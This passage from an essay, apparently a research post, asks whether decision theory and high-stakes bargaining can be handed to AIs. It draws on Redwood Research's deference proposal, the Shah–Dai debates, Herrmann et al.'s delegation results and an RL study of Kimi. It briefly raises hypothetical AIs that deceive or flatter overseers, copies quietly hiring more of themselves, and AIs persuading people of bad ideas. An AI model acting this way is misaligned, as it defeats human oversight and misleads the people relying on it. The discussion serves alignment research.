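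Shah discussed a similar problem, manipulation by other AIs. He was less optimistic about defending people's values against it, because the defender probably has to be very competent and "you can't take your time to become more competent". He thought this problem was less urgent because it was further away. He also said he had no great answer to competition between aligned superintelligent AIs and would prefer to avoid that situation. A bargaining rival creates the same time pressure. Without a good answer to that pressure, the case for deferral depends partly on there being no dangerous rival during the wait, much as Cohen's defence of CDT did.

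### How much to hand over

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes how people with little time could defer to AIs. It defines full deference as letting AIs do virtually all the work of building better successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions, at a point where people could no longer contain them if they turned out to be badly misaligned. It recommends doing this with AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed. The AIs would keep options open and remain corrigible, while people would keep the long-run choices about values, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the resources of space.

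The first AIs could be imperfect, as long as they were aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. Redwood Research calls this condition a "Basin of Good Deference". It puts the chance of success above 90% with perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers, but only if the AIs start out good enough. It also warns that deferring to AIs in a rush is very risky. The AIs would have to do well at strategy, where feedback is poor and people can't easily check the work.

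This division of labour doesn't protect the long-run choices from a bad bargain. The AIs might have to coordinate with foreign adversaries to buy time, and could make a disastrous commitment in those negotiations. People would still have the right to decide what to do with humanity's resources, but far fewer resources might be left. Redwood Research allows for partial deference, in which people keep making the strategic choices until they can trust later AIs with them. It also expects human work to become uncompetitive quickly, so partial deference might not last long.

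Shah, now at Google DeepMind, has more recently compared AI-driven alignment research to hiring. He wants to hire people more competent than himself because they will probably do better work. One risk is hiring someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at judging it. He denies that DeepMind's safety plan is to have AIs do its "alignment homework", just as he would deny that his own plan was to hire people and let them do the work.

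Kokotajlo replied that this would be like hiring ten thousand copies of one person who thinks 50 times faster than everyone else. If some of them worked in human resources and turned out badly, they could hire more like themselves before anyone noticed. Shah answered that human employees also deceive and flatter their managers, and that companies have imperfect ways of coping. He said he would be much more optimistic if these were the only problems with AI-driven research. In bargaining, though, a company can fire a bad negotiator and still have to honour the contract, which is one reason companies restrict who may sign.

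Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out when it is rational to hand decisions to an agent. They begin with a person and an agent who want the same things but have different beliefs. The person should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if she "totally trusts" the agent's expectations. For any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*, this means:

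E[*X* | the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*

In words, if she learns that the agent expects a profit of at least $100, she must expect at least $100 too. If the agent may also want different things, she must also agree with its preferences between actions once she learns what it believes and wants. The proof assumes that both maximise expected utility and that the range of possible decisions is rich enough.

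Delegating only some decisions takes much less trust. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a box contains −$5, $3 or $8 with equal probability, and Alice can take what is inside or leave the box closed. Opening it earns her $2 on average. Bob can first rule out one of the two amounts that aren't in the box. If he opens it only when the remaining two average more than zero, Alice earns $2.33 on average. Now suppose Bob enjoys opening a box as much as he would enjoy getting 50 cents. This changes none of his choices, so Alice should still delegate. But she shouldn't let him decide about every box, because he would open one that was certain to cost her 25 cents. In the original example, Bob's tastes randomly add $4 to the value he places on opening the box or subtract $3 from it, and Alice does better deciding on her own.

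This supports giving an AI work in which its decision theory can do little harm and leaving binding commitments to people. An AI may not face the same decisions its operator would have faced, though. Herrmann and colleagues note that a more capable agent can get into situations people wouldn't, such as "high-stakes automated negotiations". Their method can account for this by giving the agent a different mix of problems, including harsher demands from rivals that know how it reasons. But someone has to estimate that mix before delegating, and the mix depends on which demands the AI would give in to.

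## Would AIs reason well enough to find the right decision theory?

Thinking longer would help an AI find the right decision theory only if there is one, and there may not be. In the discussion that Tyre started, one commenter suggested that decision theory is "probably more like values than empirical beliefs". Agents with enough evidence tend to agree about the boiling point of water, but two very intelligent agents can want different things without either being mistaken. The commenter thought that an agent that starts with CDT and one that starts with EDT would each rewrite itself by its own standard and end up with different decision theories.

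Another commenter thought this extremely unlikely, arguing that greater intelligence reliably leads agents to cooperate with copies of themselves. The reply was that CDT agents will rewrite themselves to do so, but only with copies whose behaviour the rewrite can affect. The resulting decision theory, Son-of-CDT, keeps this limit. The commenter then made the weaker claim that decision theories converge roughly as prior probabilities do. Prior probabilities, the degrees of belief someone holds before seeing the evidence, converge only within classes.

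Suppose a coin lands heads either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time. Anna thinks three-quarters is 90% likely, Ben thinks it is 10% likely, and Carl gives it no chance. After a series of tosses with six more heads than tails, Anna is more than 99.9% sure of three-quarters and Ben is about 99% sure. Carl still gives it no chance, and no number of heads will change his mind. The commenter guessed, without much confidence, that all the minds anyone is likely to build would fall into one class about decision theory, as they probably do about evidence.

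It's hard to say what would play the part of the coin tosses. Payoffs don't seem to, since a CDT agent that watches a thousand pairs of copies defect and leave with $1 each has seen exactly what it predicted. If such agents change their minds, it will have to be because of an argument, and people who know the arguments well still disagree. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni quotes a writer who believes that nearly everyone who has thought hard about the subject agrees that an agent controls the policy of other agents sufficiently like it. DiGiovanni asks where anyone has argued for this. He shares the intuition that one should cooperate with an exact copy, but that intuition doesn't establish such control. An agent that accepts EDT could consider itself a single physical machine and still cooperate, because its own choice is evidence about what the other machine will do.

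The commenter who compared decision theory to values also suggested making AIs "decision-theoretically corrigible". Such AIs would avoid acts that rest on a decision theory people might reject after reflection, and would help people work out which theory they accept. They would not, for example, give away resources in the hope that a distant copy will do the same. But this precaution gives no guidance when every option rests on a disputed theory. An AI offered $1 out of $10 must either accept, as CDT recommends, or refuse, as an LDT agent might.

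If there is no single correct decision theory, the "right" one may just be the one people would accept after enough good thinking. An AI could then be far more intelligent than people and still arrive at a different one.

### Will philosophy keep up with science?

Shah and Dai debated in 2019 whether AI would widen the gap between technical and philosophical progress. They were discussing philosophy in general, but the answer matters for decision theory because the faster technology advances, the sooner an AI will have to bargain with powerful rivals.

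Dai had said that metaphilosophy is a philosophical problem too, so if people hadn't got far with it by the time they built human-level AI, the AI probably couldn't help much. Shah thought this could mean two things. Metaphilosophy may simply be hard, but that would be true whether or not people work on it now, so its difficulty is no reason to start. Or AI may be unable to help *because* people hadn't worked on metaphilosophy, but he saw no argument for that.

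Shah also separated two claims that he thought he had previously run together. One is that technical progress will be faster than philosophical progress, as it already is. The other is that AI will make the gap grow faster than it otherwise would. Only the second would be a reason to worry about AI in particular, and Shah was no longer sure he believed it. He expected AI development to roughly resemble the way evolution and learning produced people, so AIs would have roughly the human mix of abilities. If anything, he thought philosophy might gain more than technical work. People are only just capable of philosophy, which could leave more room for improvement, and AIs can learn from a great deal of philosophical writing on the internet, while experiments are slow and yield little data. He called some of these intuitions "extremely fragile and probably wrong".

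Dai answered that there is probably at least ten times as much scientific and engineering writing as philosophical writing. More importantly, scientists can discover their mistakes by running experiments, so developers can push machine learning much harder in science without it going "off the rails". He expected markets to widen the gap further, because customers pay for technical skill and companies would invest in it.

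Shah didn't think the amount of writing mattered much, because people already put more effort into technology than philosophy and AI would only continue this. But he accepted the point about experiments for AIs that work on a subject directly. He thought AIs would more likely have to work indirectly, for example through iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for building harder reasoning from many small steps that people can follow. In that case, the lack of data might be a reason for pessimism about metaphilosophy without giving technology any special advantage.

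Neither Dai nor Shah was fully convinced, but both made concessions. Dai agreed that a human-like mix of abilities could make things turn out well even if nobody solved metaphilosophy first. But he asked what people would do if human-level AI turned out to lack this mix, or if it seemed to be helping and they had no way to tell whether it was. Shah called Dai's warning about relying on abilities that nobody understands "a strong argument for your position". He admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism and had removed it from the newsletter item he was drafting. He could offer only that philosophy seemed to have improved the world over the past few centuries faster than technology had disrupted it, and he immediately added that people whose values had been corrupted along the way would think so too.

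Dai seems to have been right about the incentives. Developers have put enormous effort into coding and maths, where they can easily check answers, and AIs have improved fastest there. It's harder to say how far AIs' philosophical ability has fallen behind, because there is no accepted way to measure it. Dai's June 2026 interview with Forethought discussed whether the leading AIs' philosophical and strategic competence must lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, maths and science. It also discussed whether a good future requires people to converge on philosophical answers or well-designed institutions would be enough.

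In other recent comments, Dai has warned that AI could slow philosophy down in absolute terms. An AI that is better at sounding right than at being right may persuade people of bad ideas, or convince them that their own bad ideas are good. He would like to pause AI development and use the time to work on this problem. But he has also noted that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, because science may get stuck waiting for experiments and they don't have to wait for anything. He wasn't sure what followed from this. That possibility makes the quality of an AI's judgement even more important, because AI could produce thousands of years' worth of bad philosophy in a week.

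### Nothing to check the answer against

By late 2026, AIs were proving major mathematical theorems in a form that a computer can check line by line. The checker accepts only valid steps, so it doesn't matter how the AI found the proof or how persuasive it is. A checker can help with parts of decision theory too. It could confirm that two CDT agents playing against their copies get $1 each, or that a certain kind of agent never builds a certain kind of successor. But it can't confirm that getting $1 makes the agents irrational, which is what the dispute is about.

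Some philosophers would say this exaggerates how much philosophy differs from mathematics and science. Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a science, though not a natural one, and thinks it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. If so, an AI that is very good at mathematics and physics may well be good at philosophy. Dai challenges anyone who holds this view to produce something like Solomonoff induction for philosophy. Mathematics has axiomatic set theory, and science has idealised accounts of how to learn from evidence, such as Solomonoff induction. These are incomplete, but he sees nothing comparable that describes what philosophers do when they do philosophy well.

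One commenter in a discussion of Williamson's view argued that AIs that decided that 2 + 2 = 5 wouldn't get very far, but that if they adopted a terrible moral view, only people could stop them, and perhaps not even people. Decision theory seems to fall between arithmetic and morality in this respect. An AI that keeps losing to its rivals will get some sign that something is wrong, though perhaps too late, but one that bargains badly with distant agents it can only reason about may never get any.

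Another commenter doubted that philosophical answers are easier to check than to find, as mathematical proofs usually are, and compared philosophy to chess. To be sure that a move is the best one, a player has to consider every reply to it, every reply to those replies, and so on, which is about as much work as finding the move. Judging a philosophical argument likewise means considering the objections to it, the answers to those objections, and so on. If each claim had three serious replies, there would be 59,049 lines of argument after ten rounds. Dai thinks AIs could help to explore this tree of arguments but might have poor judgement about which branches to follow, or might expand it far beyond what any person could read. People would then be tempted to let the AIs announce the conclusion.

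Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is more hopeful that AIs can do good philosophy, but grants that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable, which makes it less clear how AIs would come to know them. A Forethought podcast episode discussed whether people could tell that an AI had become superhuman at philosophy, since they would be judging work beyond their own level. The interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that having AIs repeatedly evaluate their own reasoning would work well enough. The episode also raised the danger that people would reject whatever looked weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. That concern was about moral reasoning, but it applies at least as well to decision theory, where even the standard positions look weird to many people.

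### How much error can a reasoner survive?

The commenter who imagined ALICE asked Dai how people could trust an AI to rewrite itself until its decision theory has no flaws, if they can't verify that it has none. Dai replied that correct metaphilosophy may have a wide basin of attraction, so that reasoning gradually corrects its own errors. Suppose an error has a size of 8 on some scale. If each round of reflection halves it, it shrinks to 0.25 after five rounds, and the AI's designers don't need to be perfect. If each round makes it 10% larger instead, it grows to almost 13 after five rounds, and the AI gets worse the more it thinks.

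An AI that starts with causal decision theory (CDT) seems unable to reason its way to the right decision theory, at least if Yudkowsky is right about Son-of-CDT, the theory a CDT agent would adopt if it could modify itself. Dai guessed that people may already reason well enough about philosophy to correct their mistakes and eventually reach the right answers.

This helps with the objection that a guaranteed method for finding the right decision theory would already be a solution to decision theory. Dai's factoring analogy answers the objection only in part. People can check a factoring program's answer by multiplying the factors, but they have no such check for a decision theory, so they would have to trust the method that produced it. If the basin is wide, the method only has to be roughly right, and such a method could be much easier to find than the theory. If the basin is narrow, they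 need a nearly perfect account of good philosophy, with no way to check that they have one.

The evidence that people are inside a wide basin is fairly thin, and some of Dai's later remarks count against the claim. He has observed that philosophers who have read the same literature often reach very different conclusions. He also thinks that the vast majority of people lack both the raw ability and the philosophical tradition they would need to improve their values by reflecting on them. The basin argument could still hold if communities correct themselves over centuries even when individuals don't. But then an AI would have to imitate a whole community, including its disagreements, and a million copies of one model might all find the same bad argument convincing.

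Dai has described the basin around human values as very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. If the same is true of philosophy, an AI might easily recover from a logical error but never from poor judgment about which arguments to take seriously.

### Where a model's first views come from

Current language models already have something like opinions about decision theory, and training can change them. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Kimi, a Chinese language model, became more favourable to CDT after playing games against copies of itself in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat whatever earns it reward.

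The payoffs from the copy game in which mutual cooperation earns $3 each show how this can happen without any philosophical reasoning. Suppose the model cooperates with probability *p*, and the two copies make their random choices separately. Defecting still earns 1 + *p* dollars more on average than cooperating, so training that rewards each choice according to what it earned will keep pushing *p* down towards zero. But the model's average winnings over all its games are

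3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 3*p* − *p*²

which is $1 if it always defects and $3 if it always cooperates. The training makes the model worse off in the very games it is practising. A different procedure, which tried out whole policies against copies of themselves and kept the most successful, would have taught it to cooperate.

The training may also have affected the model's attitude to people who disagree with CDT. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. CDT recommends taking both, since the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. When the researchers told the model that LessWrong users typically favour taking only the closed box and asked whether it favoured CDT, it seemed slightly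 more dismissive of those users than before the training, in one case calling them "wannabe rationalists". This effect didn't seem to generalise.

A change in one model after training on one kind of game is weak evidence of what a much more capable AI would conclude after long reflection. But it does show that an AI's initial views can depend on how its developers assign rewards, even if they aren't thinking about decision theory.

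### Starting in the right place

DiGiovanni argues that these first views are a reason not to leave all of the thinking to AIs. He is concerned with ideas that help define what a catastrophic mistake is, where no objective test clearly shows who is right. These include decision theory and the standards for forming beliefs and for judging philosophy itself. The first AIs that people defer to will have some attitude toward all of these, and that attitude will shape later AIs.

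He illustrates the problem with an imaginary conversation between two copies of AlignedBot, which is as good as possible at everything that comes with objective feedback. They are discussing what to do about acausal trade, a form of cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can reason about each other. One copy estimates a 0.213 probability that distant superintelligences who love pointy shapes make decisions as it does. Asked why it trusts the principles behind this number, it says that they have worked in the past. The other replies that deciding whether something has "worked" also requires principles. Eventually they look up what their developers thought in 2030 and decide to idealise those views, but they don't know what idealising them means.

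A truly aligned AI might be defined as one that shares its developers' attitudes about such things, but DiGiovanni replies that nobody can observe alignment in this broad sense. An AI that hasn't tried to seize power, and that does excellent work wherever people can check it, may still have attitudes that its developers would reject on reflection. Asking it to work out the rest could then be "garbage in, garbage out". The AI also couldn't always fall back on predicting what its users would say after thinking for a very long time. Dai notes that the prediction may be too difficult in a fast-moving crisis, and that the users may not be very good at philosophy.

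DiGiovanni leaves open how much work people need to do in advance, but he discusses a partial remedy called open-minded updatelessness. An updateless agent makes its plan from the standpoint it had before it learned anything, and then sticks to it. This protects it from rivals who try to influence what it learns. In the earlier example, where A simulates B and finds that B has committed to taking $9 of the $10, an updateless A would already have decided to insist on $5 whatever it found. If B could foresee this, it would have no reason to make the commitment. But A might have made its plan when it knew very little, and would then be stuck with it.

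An open-minded agent can revise its plan when it discovers a possibility it had never considered, or changes its mind about how to assign its initial probabilities. It asks what it would have planned at the beginning with that understanding. Suppose Alice is worried about conflict and has never thought of Yudkowsky's probabilistic rule for the ultimatum game, so she adopts a policy of accepting any offer of at least $2. Proposers who know this will offer her $2. If she later learns of the rule and is open-minded, she can adopt it, and proposers who predict that she has done so will do best by offering $5. Learning that a particular proposer has committed to keeping $8 would not be a reason to change her policy, because a rival could create that sort of news on purpose.

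DiGiovanni would go further and let an agent make any revision that a maximally wise version of itself would endorse. But someone has to define "maximally wise." He imagines an AI whose definition includes following the principles it currently uses to set prior probabilities. Later the AI decides that it shouldn't think in terms of prior probabilities at all, but its definition of wisdom still requires them. The AI also has to tell a new idea from an attempt to manipulate it, which may be difficult when the idea comes from a rival. And if it fears that others will commit first, it may bind itself before it has worked out how to be open-minded.
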